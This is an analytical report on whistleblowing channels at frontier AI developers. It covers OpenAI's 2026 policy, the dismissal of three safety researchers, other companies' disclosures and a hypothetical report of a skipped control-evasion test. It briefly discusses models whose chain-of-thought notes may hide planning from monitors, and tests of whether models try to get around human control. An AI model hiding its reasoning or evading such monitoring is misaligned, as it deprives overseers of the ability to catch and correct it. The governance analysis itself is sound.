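The 2024 version was firmer. In it, OpenAI stated that it had a process for escalating "certain categories of concerns directly to the Audit Committee". It did not publish the categories, so outsiders could not have checked whether it followed them. The process may still exist internally, but employees reading the current text learn only that the committee might hear of their report.

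### How a safety concern moves

Compliance reviews a safety concern with subject-matter experts to determine whether "the right decision makers" are deciding, or have decided, with sufficient information. If so, they can conclude that the matter is a business or policy decision with appropriate people involved, and take it no further. Otherwise, they can escalate the concern "as appropriate" to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

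The Safety Advisory Group consists of staff, so a concern sent there stays within management. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in 2025 that Sandhini Agarwal, an OpenAI veteran, chaired the group and that its leadership rotated every year. Under the Preparedness Framework, the group also advises on whether safeguards are good enough for a launch, so a researcher's concern about that advice could go back to the people who gave it. Only the Safety and Security Committee consists of directors. The policy describes it as part of the company's board, although it has belonged to the Foundation since the 2025 restructuring.

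OpenAI states that this review "is not considered a formal investigation" and sets no deadline for acknowledging or finishing the review. Compliance will tell the person who raised the concern when the review has ended, but OpenAI does not promise to explain the result. The policy mentions a check for conflicts of interest for misconduct but not for this review, even though the experts who understand a disputed evaluation best may be the people who ran it.

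| | October 2024 | January 2026: misconduct | January 2026: AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who handles it | Dedicated staff for misconduct; the responsible team for launches and other business decisions | Investigators, after a check for conflicts | Compliance, with subject-matter experts |
| Reply to the reporter | Possible if the reporter gives a name | Acknowledgement in two business days, update within 30 days | Notice that the review has ended |
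| Directors | Certain categories go to the audit committee | The audit committee "may" hear of it | The safety committee hears "as appropriate" |
| Searching for an anonymous author | Forbidden | No ban in the main text | No ban in the main text |

The safety route is still better than what it replaced. In 2024 OpenAI referred concerns about launches or research plans to the team in charge of the subject, which would often be the team whose decision the employee disagreed with. That version did not mention the safety committee.

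However, the main text of the 2026 version drops the 2024 version's ban on staff seeking out anyone who had used the Integrity Line anonymously. It instead gives an assurance that OpenAI cannot access the metadata that would identify them. That is useful if the system works as described, and investigators can now exchange messages with the author through the line. But the content of a report can still reveal who wrote it. At Barclays, the chief executive had the bank's security team search for an anonymous author, and a written ban gives such a team a reason to refuse.

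OpenAI also now defines good faith as a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. The earlier policy did not define good faith, and expressly protected people whose concerns turned out to be unsubstantiated. A reasonable belief can turn out to be wrong, so most honest reporters should be safe under both policies, but the new definition might not protect someone who carelessly misread the data.

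### Why OpenAI does not investigate safety concerns formally

OpenAI's main reason is that resolving such concerns "can be a high context endeavor". A compliance officer can check receipts to find out whether someone falsified an expense claim, but judging whether a model's safeguards are adequate may require understanding months of experiments and how the company intends to use the model. OpenAI adds that people can disagree in good faith about a decision after a proper debate, and that disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong.

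It is fair to keep safety debates separate from misconduct cases, because researchers might argue less openly if every objection to a launch could start a formal inquiry into a colleague. The need for context is a reason to choose investigators who have it, but it does not explain why the review has no deadline or why people with a stake in the decision may take part.

Compliance's review would catch some serious failures, such as a launch that an executive approved without seeing a bad test result. That decision lacked sufficient information, so Compliance ought to escalate it. The review works much less well when the executive saw the result and approved the launch anyway.

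Something like this appears to have happened months before the attack on Hugging Face. Two employees emailed top executives to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and they added no new security measures, according to a *New York Times* report reproduced in part in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The two employees had used the ordinary channels that OpenAI recommends. It is not publicly known whether they, or anyone else, took the warning to Compliance or to a director. If someone had taken it to Compliance, Compliance could have closed the matter after finding that senior people knew of the concern and had made a decision.

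SB 53 may limit the effect of such a closure. If a covered employee's concern qualifies under that law, OpenAI must include it in its quarterly file for officers and directors, whatever Compliance concluded. The Raising Concerns Policy mentions the law only in its information for staff about the California Attorney General's hotline.

Outside groups have mostly praised OpenAI for publishing a policy. The Future of Life Institute noted in 2025 that OpenAI was the only company in its safety index to have released its full whistleblowing policy, though it did so after press reports about the exit agreements. Publication lets outsiders find gaps like those above. To judge how well the policy works, they would also need to know how many safety concerns Compliance receives and how many reach the safety committee, but OpenAI does not appear to have published these figures.

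### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, the date given in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

They had also been arguing inside the company about chain-of-thought, the working notes that many models write before they answer. Researchers can read these notes to catch a model that is planning something it should not, and newer designs may hide more of them. In August Balesni and colleagues proposed that AI companies agree not to build models whose notes people cannot read. Balesni discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried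 by Hindustan Times, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. He says he also gave a version without company secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt.

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. According to Balesni, its investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to delete automatically. About a week later OpenAI called all three into separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them. Greenblatt, who now works for METR, denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

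OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. They also said the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR each had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling was not limited to their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman said the use of Signal was unapproved but was not the only reason for the firings.

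The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say they received no written explanation. Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety above its near-term interests (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

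Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had once needed the access for her work and had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove it. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake, which she says she reported immediately. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what it did object to.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and may have legal reasons not to. The auto-deleted messages can neither prove the researchers guilty nor clear them. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz writes that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, given the company's record. He adds that OpenAI's description is vague enough to fit anything from a pretext to a breach that no company could overlook.

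OpenAI's stated reasons concern the handling of information and contacts outside the company. The researchers consider those reasons a pretext, and Korbak believes the real cause was his months of warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. But none of the three has publicly claimed that OpenAI punished them for using the Integrity Line or for writing to a director, so their case is weak evidence about how OpenAI treats people who use its formal channel. Balesni and Aschenbrenner had both spoken to directors before OpenAI dismissed them, and OpenAI cited their contacts with outside researchers. Some critics see a pattern, but employees who talk to a director and keep their jobs do not make the news, so outsiders don't know how unusual these two cases are.

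The policy would have given the researchers little help. OpenAI lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of unapproved communication channels as examples of misconduct. It protects reports to government bodies, but METR and Redwood are private organisations. An employee who works with them has to rely on a manager's permission and on how the company later interprets it.

### What followed, up to December 2026

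On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's directors, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory body. They urged the company to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, ensure that people could still monitor its models, and let its researchers talk openly with the wider safety field. They also asked for clear rules on staff contact with outside organisations.

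The only public answer came from OpenAI's research leaders, who wrote that they agreed with the letter's recommendations and stood by the dismissals. No director appears to have replied publicly, although the letter was addressed to the directors and questioned a decision by the managers they oversee. The directors may have responded privately or ordered a review of the case.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026) argues that under voluntary rules a company shares only what it wants to. It points out that OpenAI signed the White House accord, which includes a commitment to outside auditors, two days before it dismissed the researcher who had dealt with one. The article is an opinion piece by campaigners who support AI whistleblowers, and it takes the three researchers' side on the disputed facts. Its point about voluntary rules would be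 valid even if OpenAI were right about them.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent Altman 11 sets of questions, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*. They asked what the three researchers had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They also asked OpenAI to promise not to fire staff who shared safety information, and complained that its August reply to an earlier letter had left out the two employees' warnings about monitoring. They set a deadline of 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer by December, and none of the three researchers appears to have sued.

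On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with its four outside assessors. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but thinks they fall well short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September, and the dismissed researchers agree. The assessors cannot read the company's internal chat, for example, and none of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. That leaves employees as the main source of such information, and the terms restrict what an assessor can do with it. Apollo Research may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. An employee whom an assessor is allowed to talk to can therefore alert it to a problem, but the assessor may be unable to tell the public,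 and the published terms do not appear to require it to tell the directors.

### Whether staff will still report

Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. Wang worries that employees will be too scared to tell auditors what is going on, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Both are in a position to hear such things, but they are in a dispute with the company, and the people they describe have not spoken publicly.

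The dismissals could either increase or reduce internal reporting. Staff who no longer dare to talk to outsiders might take their concerns to Compliance instead, which OpenAI would presumably welcome. Or they might conclude that any record of dissent is dangerous. The phone checks make this more likely, even though they were meant to find the source of a leak and not the author of a report. An employee who has watched security staff ask colleagues to unlock their phones may not trust an assurance about metadata, especially since the policy no longer explicitly tells security staff to leave anonymous reporters alone.

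OpenAI could easily fix some of this by restoring the 2024 ban, naming a director staff may write to, and publishing the rules on outside contacts that the three asked for. No such rules appear to be public, apart from the terms for the four assessors.

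## What other developers disclose and whether AI staff trust the channels

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have not published full whistleblowing policies, so outsiders know their arrangements mainly from what the companies tell the Future of Life Institute. The Institute sends AI developers a questionnaire that includes 16 questions on whistleblowing. It published the answers in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. The December answers date from November.

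### What the companies' answers can establish

Most of the 16 questions are multiple-choice. A company ticks the options that fit its policy, may skip any question, and does not have to show the policy to anyone. No question asks how often directors hear about staff concerns or in what form. The closest ones ask who oversees whistleblowing and who may receive a report.

OpenAI's policy is public, so outsiders can check the company's tick-box answers against it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI answered that staff can submit reports to a board member or board committee, but the policy's lists of recipients don't include directors. OpenAI also claimed full protection for disclosures to outsiders, which in the question's wording include journalists, but added a note that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies. Neither answer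 is necessarily dishonest, since the policy doesn't forbid writing to a director. But outsiders can't make the same comparison for a company with a private policy, so its answers deserve at least as much caution.

### Google DeepMind

Google's answers were stronger than Meta's or xAI's. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google appears to have named the board or audit committee, the legal department and human resources as joint overseers in November 2025. It said its policy covered all five kinds of concern on the Institute's list, including credible safety concerns that may not violate any specific policy. A DeepMind researcher who thinks a model is dangerous should therefore be able to report it without first identifying a law that has been broken. In 2026, Google said nothing had changed.

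Google also appears to have claimed that it acknowledges reports within seven days and reaches an outcome within 90 days, and that staff can escalate a report if Google misses these deadlines. However, in 2026 the Institute scored Google 0 out of 10 for acknowledging reports within seven days and 2 out of 10 for giving feedback within three months.

The Institute disagrees with Google's claim that its policy is public because anyone can read its code of conduct. The code sets out where employees and outside workers can raise concerns and forbids retaliation, but Google keeps its more detailed internal policies private. Google has not disclosed what its directors receive, so "oversight" could mean that a committee reads every serious safety report or that it gets a page of totals. The Institute also found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment without the executives'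 agreement, so a researcher may not know whom to convince.

### Meta

Meta first appears in the published answers in 2026. It has a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that all staff can read, but the public sees only a summary in its code of conduct. Meta said the policy covered all five kinds of concern, and that its investigators could look into senior managers and hire outside experts without approval.

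Meta was also still developing a separate procedure for AI risks. Staff would use it to report breaches of Meta's safety framework (the Advanced AI Scaling Framework) or, in SB 53's wording, any "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Every report would go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer, and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Meta did not mention its board, and the Director is not described as a board member despite the title.

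If Meta is a large frontier developer under SB 53, this plan is late and incomplete, because the law already requires an anonymous channel and quarterly updates to directors. Meta's general policy may have filled the gap in the meantime, but Meta did not say so. Sending every report to the Chief AI Officer is also awkward, because many will presumably question decisions that officer is responsible for.

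Meta's staff may pay more attention to its treatment of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy executive, than to any written policy. Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars her from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, and she faces $50,000 in fines for each breach. Meta says she violated an agreement she signed when she left. The Institute rated Meta's policy reasonable but concluded that this kind of enforcement undermines it. The dispute is about a published book rather than an internal report, but that distinction may not reassure an employee deciding whether to speak up.

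### xAI

xAI gave very different answers in July and November 2025. In July, according to the Future of Life Institute, it said that human resources oversaw whistleblowing, that management had to approve any investigation, and that staff could not report anonymously. In November it said that the compliance or legal department was in charge, that investigators could start work without approval, and that staff could report anonymously.

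However, the reported scope of xAI's policy narrowed between July and November. In July the company said the policy covered credible safety concerns even when no specific rule had been broken, but in November it ticked only breaches of law on the form. It may have rewritten the policy in between, or a different employee may have filled in the form. It did not list directors as possible recipients of reports either time.

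xAI did not respond in 2026, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Since xAI last answered, SB 53 and SpaceX's share listing should have given xAI and its parent new reporting channels, but neither company appears to have explained publicly how these work for xAI's staff.

### "Not disclosed" and "does not exist"

This table shows what the companies have said about themselves, leaving aside what the law requires of them.

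| Company | Full policy public? | Who oversees whistleblowing? | Do directors receive reports? | Are safety concerns that break no law covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | No, only a code of conduct | Board or audit committee, legal and human resources | Not disclosed | Yes |
| Meta | No, only a summary | Not clearly disclosed | Not disclosed; the planned AI procedure names only executives | Yes |
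| xAI | No | Compliance or legal, as of November 2025 | Not disclosed | Yes in July 2025, no in November |
| Alibaba Cloud | No, only a code of ethics | Not disclosed, though a compliance officer receives reports | Not disclosed | Only if they break the code or a company policy |
| Mistral | No | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| DeepSeek and Z.ai | No | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

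The Institute also scores each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points. In July 2026 the averages were 5.7 for Anthropic, 5.6 for Google, 5.4 for OpenAI, 4.7 for Meta and 1.0 for xAI. Alibaba and Mistral got 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai got 0. The Institute gives no points where it finds no information, so staff at a company that scored 0 may still have somewhere to report.

The law can sometimes help show whether a company has no channel or just hasn't disclosed one. Mistral is French, so EU law probably requires it to run an internal channel, and the company says it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel. Its low score therefore probably reflects limited disclosure more than the lack of a channel. DeepSeek and Z.ai are Chinese, and the Institute notes that China has no regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers, so there is less reason to assume that either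 company has an undisclosed channel.

Small score differences between the leading companies mean little. The Institute scored Anthropic on a public document, but scored Google mainly on the company's own description of its policies. It gave OpenAI 0 for two-way anonymous communication, although under OpenAI's policy investigators can exchange messages with anonymous reporters. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) ranked the companies differently, calling OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies.

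### The campaign to publish policies and results

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) launched a campaign in July 2025 to make OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral publish more about their whistleblowing policies. More than 35 signatories had joined by January 2026. AIWI's *AI Companies*, the campaign's main page, sets out two levels of transparency and describes anything less as insufficient. All six companies had already disclosed that they had a policy.

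At Level 1, a company publishes the policy itself. The policy should state who can report, what they can report, who investigates, how long it takes and how to appeal. It should also state that it gives staff enforceable rights. AIWI considers this important because the law often does not protect people who report breaches of a voluntary safety framework.

Level 2 requires evidence that the system works. AIWI suggests that companies publish the number of reports received and resolved, their outcomes, the share made anonymously, and how many people complained of retaliation or left the company after reporting. It also wants evidence on whether staff know about the system and trust it. Readers would learn much more from these figures than from a policy, but AIWI's examples do not include the number of reports that reached directors. Companies would also have to publish the figures carefully.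 If a developer received three safety reports in a year and disclosed that one of the reporters had left, colleagues might work out who it was.

Only OpenAI met Level 1 when the campaign began, and Anthropic published its policy on breaches of its safety framework that December. None of the six has reached Level 2. The Institute gave every company it assessed 0 for measuring effectiveness in both December 2025 and July 2026. Other industries publish more. AIWI cites a 2024 study that found 54% of 70 Dutch companies published statistics on whistleblowing cases. The Institute says Microsoft publishes such figures every year, though company-wide totals would not show how many reports concerned AI safety.

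OpenAI's experience is some evidence that publishing policies improves them. AIWI and a group of experts reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy and sent detailed criticism to the company's leaders. OpenAI then issued an expanded version in January 2026, which AIWI says addressed some of the gaps. But SB 53 took effect the same month, so OpenAI had another reason to revise the policy.

### Why companies keep policies private

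Few companies have explained why they don't publish their policies. When the Institute asked xAI in July 2025, xAI replied that its policy "only applies to xAI employees". This doesn't explain why outsiders shouldn't read it, and people considering a job at xAI have a clear reason to. Asked the same question in 2026, Meta replied that its staff could read the policy and that its code of conduct summarised it, but gave no reason for withholding the full text. Neither Meta nor Alphabet responded when Transformer asked, for *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, whether they would publish a policy.

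The article suggests that executives fear making their companies unmanageable or giving staff an excuse to leak trade secrets. Those are reasons to limit what staff may disclose, but a company can publish those limits. AIWI argues that a whistleblowing policy contains procedures rather than trade secrets, which seems right. Legal caution is a more plausible motive for not publishing a policy, because employees, investors and regulators could hold a company to a detailed public promise.

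AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that an AI company had sent his group a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. He declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

### What AI staff say about the channels

AIWI has interviewed current and former staff of AI companies and run an anonymous survey. It concludes that many employees do not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One respondent felt poorly informed about the procedures and uncomfortable asking about them. Another expected that using an official channel would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former employee told AIWI that managers automatically learned when someone had taken training on internal whistleblowing.

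The campaign page gives no percentages for these findings, no sample size, and no recruitment method. Ganz and Koch report one figure from an AIWI survey of frontier lab employees, also without a sample size: 100% of respondents had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. This figure does not measure trust in internal channels, and an employee who distrusts the government might be more willing to report inside the company.

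Unanimous answers from a small sample can be weak evidence. If ten randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, up to a quarter of all employees could still disagree, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 100 respondents, that limit would fall to about 3%. But these calculations assume random selection, and people chose whether to answer AIWI, which can bias a sample of any size. Staff with a grievance may be more likely to respond to an organisation that supports whistleblowers, which would exaggerate distrust. The most frightened employees may not respond at all, which would hide some distrust.

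The survey can still show that some employees do not know how to report concerns and expect to suffer for doing so. That is enough reason for a director to ask whether the same is true at their company. It can't show how common the problem is or which company has it worst.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is running a newer survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. AIWI says employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can take part. The core questions take about five minutes, and an optional second part takes ten. The questions cover what concerns staff might raise, what stops them, and which channels they would use. Respondents do not have to name their employer, and AIWI says it will not rank companies.

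AIWI tries to exclude impostors by using controlled entry points and asking questions that only industry insiders should be able to answer. It also checks for suspicious patterns in how people complete the form, which seems to conflict with its promise to collect no metadata. A wary employee might notice this. The survey should provide better evidence than the earlier quotations, but its respondents will still be volunteers. AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results appear to be public yet.

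Known whistleblower cases have a different bias, because employees whose concerns are resolved internally have little reason to go public. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *New AIWI resource* found that people in six named cases had all tried internal channels before going outside the company. They include Shane Jones, who warned about Microsoft's image generator, and Timnit Gebru, who worked on AI ethics at Google. These cases suggest that staff will often give a company the first chance to respond, but they can't show how often the company responds well.

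A developer could measure trust much more reliably by inviting all staff to answer an anonymous survey run by an outside firm. The Institute's benchmark for good practice is that at least 70% of staff agree they can raise safety concerns without fear. No AI company appears to have published such a result. A board could commission the survey itself and have the answers sent to its non-executive directors before management sees them.

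## One concern traced through each route, and the case for and against direct access to directors

Suppose that on 10 February 2027 a safety researcher at an AI developer files an anonymous report. The company's published framework requires a test of whether each new model tries to get around human control. According to the report, a team skipped the test on the latest model with a senior executive's approval, and engineers across the company are now using the model. Assume that the developer's shares trade in the United States, that it is a large frontier developer under SB 53, that the framework is the one SB 53 requires, and that the researcher's job is to assess severe risks.

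Outsiders would probably not discover the omission on their own. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an amendment to SB 53 removed risk assessments of internally used models from the material that developers must publish. The state receives confidential summaries.

### The same report under five sets of rules

The Sarbanes-Oxley procedure would be the least useful route for this report. Listed companies must have a channel for complaints about accounting and auditing, but that requirement doesn't cover a skipped safety test. If the researcher uses the hotline anyway, the contractor running it will probably pass the report to the compliance department, which can close it as an engineering matter without telling the audit committee. If the company had told investors that it runs this test on every model, the researcher might gain protection from retaliation, but directors still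 wouldn't have to see the report.

A developer that voluntarily copied the UK champion rules would have to accept the report, because the FCA's definition of a concern includes breaches of a firm's own policies. Compliance staff could still redirect it to the ordinary routes. They could easily describe a skipped test as an everyday difference of opinion, which the FCA does not expect to go through the whistleblowing channel. If the ordinary routes failed, the researcher could come back, since the FCA regards the channel as a last resort for such disagreements. The champion could open the file at any time but would need a reason to choose it. The board's yearly report might not be due until early 2028, and it could include the case in a total without describing it.

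SB 53 sets the only legal deadline. Because the researcher is reporting a breach of the published framework, they don't need to show that anyone could die. The company must send its first monthly update around 10 March. It must also share the report and its response with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The directors should therefore hear by 31 March, unless the company had already shared that quarter's reports in January, in which case the next might not be due until 30 June, 140 days after the researcher's report.

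If the accused executive is an officer, he or she has no right to receive that file. Under the Act, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), this exception applies when an employee alleges wrongdoing "in a disclosure or response". So a researcher who learns the executive's name later can apparently add it in a reply to a monthly update. But the Act does not stop the company from letting the executive's own staff screen the report.

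Anthropic's noncompliance channel covers the report only if the Responsible Scaling Policy also requires the test. The Responsible Scaling Officer would normally receive it. If that officer approved the omission, at least one recipient must be a director, who could read the report on 10 February. If another executive approved it, the directors may have to wait for the quarterly update, which again could come as late as 30 June, unless investigators confirm the breach sooner and judge the risk material. An outside reviewer might notice if nobody told the board. Anthropic commits to commissioning a review about once a year, which covers whether it followed the policy's main procedures but not whether its decisions were good.

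At OpenAI, how the report is handled depends largely on whether Compliance treats it as misconduct or as an AI safety concern. An executive who knowingly approved the omission has arguably broken a safety policy on purpose, which is misconduct. If Compliance treats it that way, an investigator would agree the outcome with "the appropriate manager" under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). For a senior executive, that manager may be the chief executive, who may want the model in use. If Compliance treats the report as a safety concern, it can conclude that a senior executive was the right person to decide and take no further action. OpenAI also warns that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague. The researcher should therefore name the test, the model and the date, although these details make the researcher easier to identify.

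The AI Whistleblower Initiative found no commitment to quarterly reports for directors in OpenAI's policy, and no separate path for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may provide both in practice, and SB 53 requires the quarterly reports whether or not the policy mentions them.

The table treats each route on its own and assumes that "quarterly" means once in each calendar quarter.

| | Sarbanes-Oxley procedure | UK-style champion | SB 53 | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's policy |
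|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the report in scope? | No, unless it also concerns accounting or auditing | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the Responsible Scaling Policy requires the test | Yes |
| Who sees it first? | Usually a hotline contractor, then compliance staff | Whoever the company chooses | Whoever the company chooses | The Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive; also a director if it concerns the officer | Usually Compliance |
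| Who can close it? | Usually compliance staff | Usually compliance staff, who must record that they considered it | The company, but directors must still receive the report | The investigator, but the board update must still cover the report | Compliance, or an investigator with a manager's agreement |
| When must directors know? | No date | No date for this report; they get a yearly summary | By 30 June at the latest | By 30 June at the latest | No date |
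| Must the company keep the accused executive out? | No | Not explicitly | No, but an accused officer has no right to the quarterly file | Not explicitly, though a director receives reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer | It checks for conflicts in misconduct cases only |
| What if nobody tells the board? | No penalty | No regulator can penalise an AI company's champion | No specific penalty, though an employee could perhaps sue | No outside penalty, though the yearly review might notice | No stated consequence |

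### Why only two routes have a date

Under SB 53 and Anthropic's policy, directors have a right to know about a report as soon as it arrives. Under the other three, that right depends on someone deciding that the matter is serious. In this case, the people deciding may work for the executive who approved the omission. They could make an honest mistake, because the executive can tell them, perhaps sincerely, that an older test covered the same risk, and they may not know enough to disagree.

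The SB 53 date is less secure at OpenAI than it looks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for SB 53 and EU rules, makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with the Act. A limited liability company does not need a board of directors, so OpenAI could argue that only OpCo's officers must receive the quarterly file. OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly who receives it. Material changes to the framework go to the Safety and Security Committee, so the committee would see a proposal to drop the test, but not necessarily a report that someone had skipped it.

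The state's penalties also do not cover missing the deadline, though an officer who knowingly suppressed the report could face a claim under Delaware law. The penalties do cover the skipped test, but legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly's analysis.

A researcher can improve the odds of reaching the board by writing one report that qualifies under several routes. At Anthropic, for example, the report could cite both the framework that SB 53 requires and the Responsible Scaling Policy, quote each document's passage on the test, and name the executive. A screener would then have to reject the report under two sets of rules to keep it from the board.

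### If the reporter is a contractor

If a contractor reported the same facts, SB 53 would set no date for directors to see the report, because the Assembly removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and the quarterly duty applies to reports from covered employees. A developer could open the channel to contractors, but the Act would probably not require it to show their reports to directors. A contractor who trusts a covered employee could instead tell that employee, who can report the breach in good faith without having seen it.

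OpenAI's policy is then the clearest route. Contract workers normally have to approach their own employer first, except when a concern involves OpenAI employees, and an executive approved skipping that step. Anthropic promises a reporting process for its "staff", but it is unclear how many outside workers that includes. Rules like the UK's would accept the contractor's report on the same terms as an employee's. However, the FCA conceded that a firm can do less to protect non-employees from punishment by someone outside the firm, such as a staffing agency that could end the contractor's assignment.

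An expert group advising California warned that covering contractors could force developers to build additional channels. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report* responds that EU law already requires channels open to suppliers, evaluators and others. This slightly overstates the law, which protects such people when they report but requires companies to open internal channels only to their own workers. The article's stronger point is that Meta and OpenAI already have public reporting channels in the EU that they could extend to the United States.

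### If only a voluntary framework requires the test

If the researcher is again an employee but the test appears only in a voluntary framework, skipping it does not in itself break SB 53. The researcher could still use the anonymous channel by reporting a catastrophic danger in good faith. But a missing test shows only that nobody has checked whether the model is dangerous, and a screener could point this out. The researcher would have a stronger case if the company had falsely claimed in public that it ran the test.

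OpenAI's employees already have to make this distinction. When OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May, it wrote that its older Preparedness Framework included "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements" (OpenAI, 2026). An employee who sees a breach of the Preparedness Framework therefore needs to check whether the broken promise also appears in the newer document. If it does not, OpenAI's own policy still covers the report but sets no deadline for telling directors about it.

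Anthropic's own channel would work as before, because it exists for breaches of a voluntary policy. The directors should still hear of the report by 30 June, although only Anthropic's promise would guarantee it. A UK-style champion's duties would also stay the same.

Companies can also dispute what a binding framework requires. OpenAI did so over GPT-5.3-Codex, telling Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". If the legal department similarly concludes that the framework didn't require the skipped test, a screener will probably close the report for that reason.

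### The case for letting staff write to directors

The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter called for an anonymous process through which staff could raise risks with the board. The strongest reason for such a process is that someone in management who screens reports is least reliable when a report accuses the people he or she works for. Those reports also most need a director's attention. A head of engineering can correct an ordinary lapse, but if a senior executive approved it, correcting it requires someone who can overrule that executive.

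A screener's overall accuracy can hide this problem. A screener might receive 100 reports in a year, five of them serious, with two of those five accusing executives. If the screener wrongly closes those two and handles the rest correctly, 98% of the decisions are right. A board that looked only at that figure would be satisfied, even though it never saw the two cases that only it could resolve.

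Direct access is also faster. An email to the chair of the safety committee on 10 February could reach a director that day, and the director could not later claim ignorance of the skipped test. Delaware case law gives boards some reason to want such a route, since a judge counted it against Boeing's directors that the board had no channel for internal safety complaints.

There is less evidence that writing to directors is safer for the employee. AIWI cites figures from the SEC's whistleblower cases showing that about 75% of successful whistleblowers had first reported inside their company, compared with 95% of those in documented retaliation cases. Some gap is to be expected, because an employer can only punish a report it knows about, and people who go straight to a regulator can often keep their employer from finding out. The figures also do not separate reports to directors from reports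 to managers. At Barclays, anonymous letters to directors still reached the chief executive they criticised, and he tried to find the author.

### The case against

Directors work part-time, and a large company's hotline can receive more than a hundred reports a year, many of them about pay or colleagues. Reading 120 reports at half an hour each would take a director 60 hours, before any investigation. A director who has spent an hour reading complaints about managers may well skim a report about a missing test.

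This objection is much weaker if only safety reports go to directors, but there is little evidence on how many there would be. The AI Whistleblower Initiative argues that wider reporting channels in the EU did not produce overwhelming numbers, citing a 2021 survey by EQS, which sells reporting software. EU countries had until December 2021 to apply the new rules, so the survey cannot show much about their effect. Small organisations may get very few reports of any kind. A credit union told the FCA in 2015 that a year without one would not be unusual. An AI company's directors can find out by asking how many safety reports their own company received last year.

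Directors' lack of technical context is harder to fix. A director who reads that a team skipped a test cannot easily tell whether an older test covered the same risk. The director would naturally ask management, which may mean asking the executive's own staff. Paul Christiano and Zico Kolter, on the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, could question the executive's explanation themselves, but the two members of Anthropic's committee do not come from AI research and would probably need an adviser.

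Directors can also act too quickly on a report nobody has checked, as OpenAI's board arguably did with the 2023 memo about Sam Altman. But the directors could not have judged whether the memo needed an investigation if they had never seen it.

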